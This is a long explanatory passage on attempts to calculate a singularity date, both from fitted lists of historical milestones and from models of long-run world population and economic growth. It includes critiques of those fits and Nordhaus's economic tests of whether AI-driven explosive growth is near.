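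In Moscow, the physicist Alexander Panov compiled his own list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", which he presented in 2003. He converted each gap between revolutions into a rate by dividing one by its length in years, so a 50-year gap becomes 0.02 transitions a year. He also fitted the French group's formula with a larger scale ratio, making each gap 2.67 times shorter than the one before, and his series converged in 2004.

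### A worked example

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) gives a newer list that covers only human history. Five of its milestones are the Renaissance (1458); the industrial revolution (1769); modern physics (1896); nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor (1951); and the Internet (1995). If the gaps between milestones shrink by a constant factor, each gap takes up the same share of the time left before the critical date. You can therefore estimate that date by trying several and choosing the one that makes the shares most nearly equal.

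| Gap | Years | Share of time left, if the date is 2010 | If 2032 | If 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance to industrial revolution | 311 | 56% | 54% | 48% |
| Industrial revolution to modern physics | 127 | 53% | 48% | 38% |
| Modern physics to nuclear energy | 55 | 48% | 40% | 27% |
| Nuclear energy to Internet | 44 | 75% | 54% | 30% |

The best date is 2032, which gives the logarithms of the shares the smallest spread. A date of 2010 makes the last gap's share too large, and 2100 makes the later gaps' shares too small.

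Modis adds a sixth milestone, AI, which he dates to 2023. This makes the last gap 28 years, or 76% of the time that remained before 2032, and moves the best date to 2053. Someone else might date AI to 2012, when neural networks began to take over the field. That 11-year change would shorten the last gap to 17 years and move the best date 23 years earlier, to about 2030.

The last few entries in a list determine the critical date, even when the list reaches back billions of years. In the list that Kurzweil used, *Homo sapiens* appears 555,000 years ago and people tame fire 230,000 years later. In Modis's newer list, fire comes first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* follows more than 400,000 years later. Such changes barely move the critical date, because a few decades make no difference to gaps that long.

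### The fits for 2029 and 2027

The Russian historian Andrey Korotayev applied one method to both lists. He plotted the rate of transitions, y, against the time left before a trial date, and looked for the date that gave the best fit to

y = C/(t* − t)^β

where t* is the critical date, and C and β are constants. Korotayev obtained nearly the same curve twice.

| List | Entries | C | β | Critical date | R² |
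|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil–Modis | 27 | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 20 | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for. Since β is so close to one, Korotayev simplifies the equation to y = C/(t* − t), which solves

dy/dt = y²/C

This is hyperbolic growth with d = 1. When the rate of transitions doubles, it rises four times as fast. With C at about two and a critical date of 2029, the equation gives one transition per thousand years in AD 29 and one per century in 1829. Each gap between transitions lasts about half of the time left before the critical date.

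The R² values look more impressive than they are. In the Kurzweil–Modis list, the time left before 2029 shrinks from ten billion years to less than a century, so even large errors in single gaps look small by comparison. The actual gaps each take up between 34% and 75% of the time left. Picking each share at random between 20% and 80% would typically still give an R² of about 0.995 with the same kind of fit.

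The equation can also be tested against events since the lists were compiled. Starting from the Internet in 1995, it predicts further milestones of the same importance in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and mid-2026. Modis counts only one, AI. A more generous compiler could add smartphones and gene editing and bring the series back on schedule, so the result depends on what the compiler counts as a milestone.

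Modis reported a similar failure for a steeper version of the trend, in which complexity grows exponentially from one milestone to the next. In an update twenty years after his original article, he noted that such growth would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none. The gaps between milestones, of 13, 7 and 3 years, would have shrunk toward zero in the early 2020s.

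### Why Korotayev expects a slowdown

Korotayev takes these dates as signs of a long slowdown, not an explosion, and thinks the slowdown began decades ago. His main evidence is that world population no longer follows von Foerster's curve, which has almost the same exponent and critical date as the curve fitted to the milestones. He also cites research that finds slower economic and technological growth in recent decades.

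Population and milestones could follow similar curves by coincidence, but Korotayev argues that they are connected. He relies on calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next. If α is that factor and n is the number of revolutions so far, population is

N = N₀αⁿ

Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

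dn/dt = (1/ln α) × (dN/dt)/N

The number of revolutions per year is therefore proportional to the population's growth rate. On von Foerster's curve, with its exponent rounded to one, that growth rate is 1/(t* − t), so the rate of revolutions follows a hyperbola with the same critical date. The constant 1/ln α is about one, whereas Korotayev found two, but Fomin also got a value closer to one when he dated each rate to the middle of its gap instead of the beginning.

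If this connection is real, milestones should have become rarer when population growth slowed. Taken literally, it implies that they would eventually stop, not just slow gradually as Korotayev suggests. Panov's last entry is the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991, when the world had about 5.4 billion people. The next milestone would come at 13 to 15 billion, well above the projected peak of 10.3 billion. But AI, if it counts as a milestone, arrived when there were only about eight billion people.

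Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian psychologist who studied cosmic and human history as one process, took the critical date more seriously. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) expected a turning point around the middle of the century, comparable to the origin of life. Civilisation might collapse and eventually leave a lifeless planet, settle for a time at its present complexity, or spread its influence into the cosmos. He thought the outcome depended on whether people's ability to restrain violence kept up with the power of their technology. He had once put the odds of surviving the century at about even, but by 2017 he considered that too optimistic.

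For the date, Nazaretyan relies on what he calls the unanimous result of three independent researchers: Panov, Kurzweil and the Australian economist Graeme Snooks, who studied the acceleration of evolution in a 1996 book. Korotayev disputes this. He says Snooks never tried to calculate a critical date, Kurzweil did not extend his curve mathematically, and Panov got 2004. By his account, then, none of the three calculated a mid-century date.

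### Schmidhuber's halvings

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber derived a date of 2040 from the history of computing, in which he saw the intervals between major advances halving each time. He published a version of the series in 2003, in *The New AI*, and called it a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking". *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* set out the steps in 2006. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, and Charles Babbage designed a program-controlled computer about two centuries later. The theory of computation and the first working computers followed after another century, and the World Wide Web after another half-century, in 1990. On this pattern, the next radical change was due by 2015, and the remaining intervals add up to 25 more years.

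Neural networks did transform AI at about that time, but Schmidhuber had instead expected universal learning algorithms and programs that search for ways to improve themselves. He expects the next revolution in about 2027 or 2028.

He then extended the pattern to 40,000 years of history, using a lifetime of 80 years as his unit. Modern humans began to colonise the world from Africa 2⁹ lifetimes before 2040, agriculture began 2⁷ lifetimes before, writing 2⁶, and so on down to the personal computer and the Web, half a lifetime before. He allows each date an error of not much more than 10%, but windows that wide cover more than a quarter of the whole period, so anyone compiling such a list has many events to choose from. Some of his choices still fall outside the windows, such as the Mongol Empire at its largest and the Reformation, which he lists at 2³ lifetimes, or the year 1400, though both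 are off by nearly 20%.

### The bias of memory

Schmidhuber himself raised the most serious objection to these lists, which is that people remember recent events in finer detail, so almost any list they make will seem to accelerate towards the present. He imagined a historian in 1525 who noted the arrival of printing in Europe in about 1444, the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years or so after that. The historian could have predicted that history would converge in about 1540. Schmidhuber also warned readers that he might be biased, because he was born in 1963 and very much wanted to live to see 2040.

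He suggested a rule that would produce the effect, in which people give the same amount of memory to each of the periods from one to two lifetimes ago, two to four, four to eight, and so on. Each period is twice as long as the one after it but contains the same number of remembered events, so the number of events per year is inversely proportional to their distance from the present. This is Korotayev's simplified equation, with the year someone writes the list in place of the critical date.

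A real acceleration and a bias of memory therefore both predict an exponent of one and a very good fit. If the acceleration is real, the critical date should stay fixed as people compile new lists, whereas memory bias should make later lists give later dates. There is too little evidence to settle this, but the date in the worked example does move later, as bias predicts, from 2032 for a list that ends with the Internet to 2053 when AI in 2023 is added.

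Modis had his own doubts. In a 2012 book chapter, he described a woman who told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and belonged on his list. He asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook was. He later answered the objection by arguing that a short list of supremely important events should hold up over time. His fits also depend mostly on the six latest milestones, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone has forgotten an event of that importance since the Renaissance.

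That reply addresses forgotten events, but not how compilers divide the events they remember. Modis puts electricity, the telephone, the aeroplane, relativity and the First World War into a single milestone. Splitting it in two would have changed the gaps around it, and therefore the critical date. His newer list also draws on 25 milestones supplied by ChatGPT, which was trained largely on modern writing and probably reproduces its biases.

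### Do independent lists help?

Korotayev also distrusted the lists at first because he had many complaints about the choice of milestones and their dates. He changed his mind when the two lists produced almost the same equation. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work, and their original lists had no sources in common. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, the entries in the two lists correspond only loosely.

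This makes it unlikely that either man picked his milestones to produce that equation. It is weaker evidence against a bias of memory, because both looked back from the early 2000s and relied on modern science and history. Their lists are also most alike in the part of the record that determines the critical date.

| Modis, as Kurzweil used the list | Panov |
|---|---|
| Printing, the New World, scientific method: 1461 | Printing and manufacture: about 1500 |
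| Steam engine, political revolutions: 1775 | Steam and electricity: about 1835 |
| Modern physics, cars, aeroplanes: 1900 | No entry |
| DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy: 1950 | Information revolution: 1950 |
| Internet, human genome: 1995 | End of the communist bloc, global information: 1991 |

Both lists have an entry in 1950 and end in the 1990s, so their similar critical dates are not very surprising. Korotayev considers the close agreement between the dates largely a coincidence and puts more weight on the shape of the curve.

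Korotayev's later paper, *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024), provides a better answer to the memory objection. It finds the mirror image of his curve in the early universe, where transitions became rarer in proportion to the time since the Big Bang. A preference for recent events can't explain why a list is most crowded at its oldest end. But the early universe is a separate series, and a real slowdown there doesn't show that the acceleration towards the present is also real.

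### Work since 2020

Researchers have since paid more attention to what might follow the critical date. David LePoire, of Argonne National Laboratory, edited a collection on the subject with Korotayev in 2020. In *Exploring Time Patterns in Big History*, LePoire divides evolution on Earth into three phases, which began about five billion, five million and five thousand years ago. Life stored information in DNA, early humans in their brains and civilisations in writing. LePoire suggests that these phases may form the first half of a large S-curve. The singularity would then be the midpoint, where change is fastest, and later phases would take longer again. He leaves open whether change will slow down, speed up further or end in collapse. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* also considers continued growth at a slower pace, which would put less stress on people and organisations. Modis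 has forecast slowing change since 2002, and does so again in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026).

LePoire's three starting points can't be used to calculate a critical year, because he rounds them heavily and measures them back from the present. The pattern therefore converges on the present no matter when someone reads it.

LePoire also describes a shorter series that converged long ago. After the emperor Constantine accepted Christianity in 313, the Church stayed largely united until the split between Rome and the East in 1054. LePoire's next divisions are the rival popes of 1378, Luther's Reformation in 1517, Dutch independence from Spain in 1609 and the end of the Thirty Years' War in 1648. The gaps are about 740, 324, 139, 92 and 39 years, so each is roughly half as long as the one before. LePoire ends the series in 1648, and nothing became infinite, although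 the gaps would have shrunk to zero in about 1687 if they had kept halving.

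## The long history of economic growth: from population to 2047

A list of milestones depends on what its compiler counts as one. Economists who study the very long run instead use world population and gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. This work has produced two forecasts. Robin Hanson, who organised the 1998 debate on Vinge's singularity, thinks growth moves in steps and that the next step may come within a century. He offered ten candidate dates between 1963 and 2162, six of them in the long range. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted a smooth curve that goes to infinity in about 2047, in the middle range.

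### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster fitted a hyperbola to population without an economic theory. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) supplied one. Inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people use it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, doubling the population doubles the rate at which technology improves. Kremer added Malthus's assumption that people multiply whenever food allows, until income falls back to subsistence.

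Let p be population, A the level of technology, g research productivity per person and ȳ subsistence income. Land is fixed, and α, between zero and one, measures how strongly output responds to labour. The model then takes three lines:

Ap^(α−1) = ȳ, so p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

(dA/dt)/A = gp

(dp/dt)/p = [1/(1−α)] × (dA/dt)/A = [g/(1−α)]p

In the first line, technology sets the size of the population, and in the second, population sets the growth rate of technology. Together, these relationships make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with d = 1.

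Kremer tested this on 37 periods going back a million years. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the theory requires. Starting from the three billion people alive in 1960, that slope implies that population would become infinite 63 years later, in 2023.

Kremer did not forecast this, because a fuller version of his model avoids it. In that version, population takes time to respond to income, so once technology improves fast enough, births can't keep up and people get richer. Above some income they choose smaller families, and population growth peaks and then falls without famine or collapse.

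His more original test compares places instead of periods. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea covered land bridges and cut several regions off from one another. If people produce ideas, the largest region should have advanced the most by 1500, when Europeans were just restoring contact.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
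| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set g) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Larger landmasses had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

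Kremer puts the odds of four regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24. That is modest evidence, and large regions have other advantages. The geographer Jared Diamond later argued, for example, that Eurasia had more plants and animals that people could domesticate. The model also fits the numbers only loosely. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual population density, and it requires a growth coefficient about six times the one Kremer found in the world population record.

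### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised until 2000, Hanson (1998) interprets the same history as a few long periods, or growth modes, in which the economy doubles at a constant rate. Occasionally, a faster mode that has existed for some time on a small scale becomes large enough to determine the growth rate of the whole economy.

To join an old mode with output x to a new one with output y, he used the formula

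C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The switch between growth modes is abrupt when the parameter a is large and very gradual when a is near zero. Fitted to 54 estimates of world product since two million BC, the formula gave an abrupt switch to farming (a = 2.4) and a gradual one to industry (a = 0.094). Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode.

| Mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Times faster than the mode before |
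|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 |

Hanson estimated that the actual doubling time in 2000 was about 15 years, longer than the 6.3 years. In his model, the world was then only partway through the slow transition to industry, and the growth rate still had further to rise.

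Hanson assumed that the next mode would outpace industry by one of the factors in the last column. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. If the economy doubled every two weeks, it would grow about 67 million times larger in a year. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first shows in the growth figures for 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

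To estimate when it would start, he assumed that industry would end after about as much growth as an earlier mode had produced. His estimate depends on which earlier mode he used, how he measured growth, and whether he used the formula above or a simple sum of four exponential curves, which fitted almost as well.

| Method | Copying a mode of economic growth | Copying brain growth |
|---|---|---|
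| Sum of four exponentials | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Formula above, counting doublings of world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Formula above, counting doublings of the mode itself | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the dates had passed before he finished the paper. He concluded from the rest that a very dramatic change was likely within the next century. In the abstract of the final version, he wrote more cautiously that the record "weakly suggests" such a change.

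### How much two transitions can show

The record of world product contains only two changes of growth mode, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. The third speed-up in Hanson's table compares the growth of an economy with the growth of animals' brains, which he admits isn't obviously a kind of economic growth. Two or three ratios that happen to be similar can't show how much the next one might differ.

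The hunting rate rests on very few numbers. Hanson used a genetic estimate of ten thousand people two million years ago, and the usual figure for 10,000 BC is about four million. Those two figures alone imply 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, so revising either estimate would change the ratio. *Testing My Growth Model*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras as "pretty poor".

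The speed also depends on the choice of model. The sum of four exponentials includes an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. This makes some of the jumps between modes smaller, and the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. Hanson announced the idea on a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), where he gave a range of one month to four years and expected the change within about fifty years. In the same month he published *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), in which he argued from the supply of investment capital that fast growth was roughly a century and a half away.

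Hanson checked his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials then predicted 35-fold growth in world product by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred formula predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

Growth since then has also been slower than his formula implies. By the formula, world product should have doubled in about thirteen years after 2000, but it took nineteen.

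### Roodman's hyperbola

Roodman returned to the smooth curve but added chance. A plague or a lucky invention can shift history by centuries, and the effects compound, so a single curve with some error around it doesn't describe the process well. Loosely, the model in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is

growth rate of y = sy^B + δ + ε

where y is gross world product, s is a constant, δ is a steady gain or loss and ε is a random shock at every instant. B does the work of d in the equation for hyperbolic growth, so a positive value gives the curve a critical date.

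Using estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman found that B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy therefore raises its growth rate by about 46%, and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long.

His essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) shows how much chance can shift the dates. He started twenty simulated histories in 10,000 BC. One exploded by 3000 BC, while others still hadn't by AD 5000. The median explosion for simulations from that starting point came in 1527. When he started from the actual world product of 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

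Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the infinity avoidable, but the probability that the economy never explodes came out at about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Like the sixteen years, that figure is calculated on the assumption that growth follows the form of the equation, so it isn't evidence that growth does.

He also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given year and checking where the next figure fell among the simulated futures. World product in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high, even though the earlier data by then included early industrial growth. Since 1990, four figures in a row have been low compared with the simulations.

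On Roodman's curve, world product should be about 70% larger in 2026 than in 2019, but it has grown by only roughly a fifth. Roodman posted the technical paper as a working paper in May 2026, still with a median of 2047, but its text dates from June 2020 and its data end in 2019. Nobody appears to have refitted the model to later data. A refit would almost certainly give a date later than 2047, because the economy is smaller than the curve predicted and is growing at less than half the pace the curve requires.

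### What Roodman makes of the infinity

Roodman doesn't expect world product to become infinite. One reason he gives, which is close to Ord's point about feedback loops, is that real inventions take time to adopt. He illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit a year. Over the first generation it reinvests enough to add one unit to each input, and later generations add to each input in proportion to output. The inputs go from 1 to 2, to 6 and to 42. Yearly output goes from 1 to 4, to 36 and to 1,764, because better technology multiplies what the other inputs produce. Growth speeds up enormously, but output is still finite after any number of generations.

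Another reason is that the model leaves out factors such as the natural resources that a growing economy uses up. When Roodman added them, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He takes the infinity as a sign of instability, which could mean a disaster or a boom, most plausibly caused by AI. He suspects that any realistic model of the very long run has to be unstable, and that models which settle into steady growth are missing something. On this reading, 2047 is hardly a forecast of a singularity, though other writers often cite it as one.

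### One curve or several steps

Hanson's modes and Roodman's hyperbola describe the same few dozen data points. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, treats it as undisputed that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution, but leaves open whether it accelerated continuously or jumped.

*Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) makes the extreme case for continuity. It finds no stagnation before the Industrial Revolution, no take-off after it, and no sign that the revolution changed the path of growth. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) explains why output would climb more steeply than population on such a path. If the surplus each person produces rises in proportion to population, the total surplus rises with the square of population, and both go to infinity on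 the same date. Roodman's B of 0.55 implies a similar exponent, about 1.8 instead of 2.

Hanson also tried a hyperbola, which missed the data by an average of 10%, compared with less than 2% for his modes. But the hyperbola was bound to do worse, because it has only three adjustable numbers and his modes have eight.

The prediction errors of Roodman's model are better evidence that growth came in steps. If one law of accelerating growth covered the whole record, the model's predictions should have been too low about as often as too high, in no particular order. Instead they were too low for a century and later too high for three decades. A jump to a new growth mode, followed by steady growth, would produce this pattern.

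The critical dates also suggest that growth has fallen behind the hyperbolic curve, since fits to later data give later dates. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) fits world product with a hyperbola that the data follow until about 1950, and its constants imply an infinity in 1979. Hanson's fit, with data to 2000, gives 2004, and Roodman's, with data to 2019, gives 2047. The date also receded in Johansen and Sornette's fits to population, but the three methods compared here differ, so the comparison shouldn't be given too much weight.

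The two readings differ less in practice than they seem to. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* argues that if each mode doubles a similar number of times and each is faster than the last, the transitions between them must get closer together. The hunting economy took two million years to double nine times. Nine doublings at two weeks each would take about four months, and the mode after that might last a day. A long enough series of steps therefore converges on a date, just as a hyperbola does. Hanson doesn't draw this conclusion because he expects growth to run into physical limits within a few decades of the next transition. The two readings do imply different warning signs. On a hyperbola, growth should rise well in advance, whereas Hanson's next mode could be almost invisible a year or two before it took over.

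### The ancient numbers

All of this work depends on estimates for periods when nobody measured population or output. Before about 1800, estimates of world product are mostly estimates of population multiplied by a subsistence income. Roodman's first figure, $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, is four million people at $400 each. The early economic figures are therefore not independent evidence that population growth accelerated.

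The economist Bradford DeLong compiled the series that Hanson used. In *Estimating World GDP* (1998), he observes that published population estimates mostly agree, which doesn't make them correct. However, one estimate for around 5000 BC is eight times the others.

Kremer has a partial defence. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth over the next period looks too fast, so random errors make small populations appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what his theory predicts. He also argues that his main source did not assume a hyperbola, since it describes population as rising after great inventions and then levelling off. And early growth was so slow that even a large proportional error changes the rate very little. Population clearly grew faster in the last thousand years than in the Stone Age, but Hanson's reading also fits this. The forecast date depends on the exact shape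 of the curve, and nobody has good enough data to determine that shape.

### The break around 1960

The more serious problem concerns recent growth, for which the data are good. Kremer's slope implies that a population of 8.3 billion should grow by more than 4% a year, but it is growing by less than 1%. In 1993 he had only a couple of low growth figures, and his main statistical test found little evidence of a break in the trend. He still believed there was one, because growth had fallen below the trend as a result of prosperity rather than war or plague.

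Scott Alexander built his 2019 essay on the cancelled singularity around this break. A rich society that has fewer children can send more of them to university, but it eventually runs out of people to send. After 1960 the economy kept growing but its growth no longer accelerated, as one would expect if greater wealth had stopped leading to more people and nothing else had changed.

Kremer discusses a version of the theory, from the economist Charles Jones, in which the consequences are worse. Suppose each discovery makes the next one somewhat harder to achieve in proportion to what people already know:

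dA/dt = gpA^φ, with φ less than one

The growth rate of technology then settles at n/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of population. If population stops growing, as the United Nations expects in the 2080s, technological growth gradually fades, and the past acceleration would have been a temporary effect of population growth.

Roodman doubts that population explains so much. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. This doesn't refute Jones, because American inventors can draw on ideas from a growing world. But Roodman is right that economists have no theory of two centuries of steady growth as simple as the theory of acceleration. In the standard models, growth is steady because the modeller assumes that technology and labour grow at fixed rates.

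### Machines in place of people

Alexander suggests that artificial researchers could make the number of minds at work rise with economic output again. They wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people, as long as a richer society could buy and run more of them.

*Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), makes the argument with standard growth models. Most of these models predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour, because output then pays for more capital, which produces more output.

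*The limits to explosive growth*, from FAI, an American think tank, objects that this result balances on a knife edge. Suppose machines do all the work and the economy reinvests a share s of its output, so that

dK/dt = sAK^α

where K is capital, including the machines. If α is even slightly below one, growth slows down for ever. If it is above one, K becomes infinite at a finite date. FAI thinks diminishing returns, which it regards as perhaps the most basic principle in economics, should keep α below one.

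The objection is fair against anyone who treats explosion as automatic, but the knife edge is a problem for FAI because steady growth requires an α of exactly one. Better technology also counteracts diminishing returns by raising the output of every machine. Whether α would be above or below one in the real economy depends on how research and production work, and can't be inferred from twelve thousand years of data on world product.

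We also can't tell from that record when the loop would restart. If it broke around 1960 and machines restart it, the date depends on when they can do the work of researchers. Roodman's date of 2047 comes from a curve based on the assumption that the loop never broke.

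## The claim of an economic singularity

If machines were about to restart the loop between people, ideas and output, economic statistics might show early signs of it. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel prize in 2018, looked for these signs in a 2015 working paper. He concluded both there and in the published version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), that no singularity was near. The few signs that pointed towards one implied a date of about 2100 or later.

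Nordhaus used "economic singularity" in the economists' usual sense, to mean growth that accelerates without bound. The writer Calum Chace used it as the title of a 2016 book about a time when machines do most jobs so cheaply that most people become unemployable. The phrase can also mean a date on which economic crises converge, as in the series that the French group fitted to Grou's list. These events needn't happen together. In Nordhaus's model, for example, wages rise faster and faster as the singularity approaches.

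### What people buy when computing gets cheap

Computers could improve enormously without making the whole economy grow much faster. Growth in total output is roughly an average of the growth in each kind of good, weighted by its share of spending. If computing improves by 30% a year but takes only 5% of spending, it adds 1.5 percentage points to growth. It can add more only if its share rises, and since the price of computing is falling, people would have to increase their purchases faster than the price drops.

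Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is one if people buy 1% more computing, relative to other goods, when its relative price falls by 1%, so computing's share of spending stays the same. The table starts from the 5% share and assumes that everything else improves by 1% a year.

| Elasticity | Computing's share after 20 years | Overall growth | Share after 40 years | Overall growth |
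|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 12.5% | 89% | 27% |

If the elasticity is low, computing becomes almost free and almost irrelevant to growth, but if it is high, computing comes to dominate the economy. Even then, growth cannot exceed 30% a year, the rate at which computing itself improves, so a shift in spending can accelerate growth dramatically but not without limit.

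In *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, the Australian economist John Quiggin made the same argument. He called steady growth a knife-edge because it needs an elasticity very close to one. He thought the true figure was slightly above one, since information technology had taken a growing share of investment but still drove only a small part of the economy. As a reason it might stay near one, he pointed to weather forecasting, where each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computing power, much as in Vinge's half-serious law about software.

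Nordhaus had already found evidence against the high-elasticity case. In a 2008 study of American industries between 1948 and 2001, he found that the economy had shifted towards industries with slow productivity growth, which lowered overall productivity growth by about half a percentage point a year. Economists call this Baumol's disease, after William Baumol, who pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it ever did, while other things get cheaper.

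The same question now applies to spending on AI. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), written in November, Quiggin says the elasticity has been close to one for decades, so information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and tokens have become much cheaper while demand has grown fast. He thinks AI is slightly more likely to transform fields such as programming and mathematics, and leave many others largely unchanged, than to take over the economy, but adds that nobody can tell for sure.

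### When capital can replace labour

Nordhaus's other route to a singularity goes through production. Let Y be output, K the number of machines, B the work each machine can do, L the number of workers, and a the weight given to capital. Then

Y = [a(BK)^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The ratio of capital's income to labour's is

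[a/(1 − a)] × (BK/L)^ρ

When σ is above one, ρ is positive and capital's share of income rises as machines improve. When σ is below one, ρ is negative and the share falls, because better machines make the scarce workers more valuable.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes a typical simulation from Nordhaus's paper, with a fixed amount of labour, machines that improve by 10% a year and a σ of 1.25. The mechanism is easiest to follow if the number of machines is also fixed, so that the growth rate is capital's share of income multiplied by 10%. The table assumes that capital starts with a third of income.

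| σ | Now | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% share, 3.3% growth | 13% share, 1.3% growth | 4% share, 0.4% growth |
| 1 | 33% share, 3.3% growth | 33% share, 3.3% growth | 33% share, 3.3% growth |
| 1.25 | 33% share, 3.3% growth | 56% share, 5.6% growth | 77% share, 7.7% growth |

If the number of machines is fixed, growth levels off at 10%, but investment removes that ceiling. Once machines do nearly all the work, output is close to cBK, where c is a constant. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output, the number of machines grows at a rate of scB, before wear and tear. Since B rises by 10% a year, so does this growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating even though the pace of innovation is constant. Output is still finite at every date, as it was in Kurzweil's equations.

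Wages in this model are proportional to (Y/L)^(1/σ). With a σ of 1.25, wages grow four-fifths as fast as output, so workers get richer at an accelerating pace while their share of total income shrinks towards zero. This is almost the opposite of what Chace had in mind.

### Nordhaus's six tests

An economy on this path should show several signs well before growth explodes. Nordhaus checked for six of them in American data, mostly official statistics since the Second World War.

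| Measure | What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing down | Fail |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rising slowly | Pass, about a century away |
| Price of capital goods | Falls faster and faster | Falling fast for computers, slowly for the rest | Fail |
| Capital relative to output | Rises | Falling | Fail |
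| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rising slowly | Pass, more than a century away |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing down | Fail |

*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the results to mean that the singularity will not come before 2100.

The two passes are weak evidence for a singularity even in the next century, because other things can raise capital's share of income, such as monopoly profits or expensive land. The four failures are better evidence, but only against a singularity that approaches gradually. Nordhaus's model holds σ constant. A machine that could do work no earlier machine could do would change σ, and that change couldn't be detected in decades of data from before the machine's invention.

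Newer figures for some of these measures are closer to what a singularity would produce. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of income in non-farm business at about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, down from about 63% in 2000 and the lowest since its records began in 1947. If the share kept falling at its average pace since 2000, it would reach 10% in the 2140s, still more than a century away.

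American labour productivity grew by between 2% and 3% in both 2024 and 2025, up from about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. This growth was no faster than during the computer boom of 1995 to 2005, which faded, and little of it can yet be credited to AI. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Bank of America's economists put AI's measured effect at 0.1%, compared with global growth of 3.5%. They expected the eventual boom to be ten times as large, or only about 1%. In *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (2026), the economist Justin Wolfers was "still waiting for AI's productivity boom" at the end of November.

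Surging investment in data centres should raise information capital's share too, but it complicates the productivity figures. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP counts the huge spending on buildings and equipment right away, which can overstate AI's immediate contribution. Companies often treat the cost of training a model as a running expense, so GDP can also understate the benefits that spread to other industries.

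### Growth from automation

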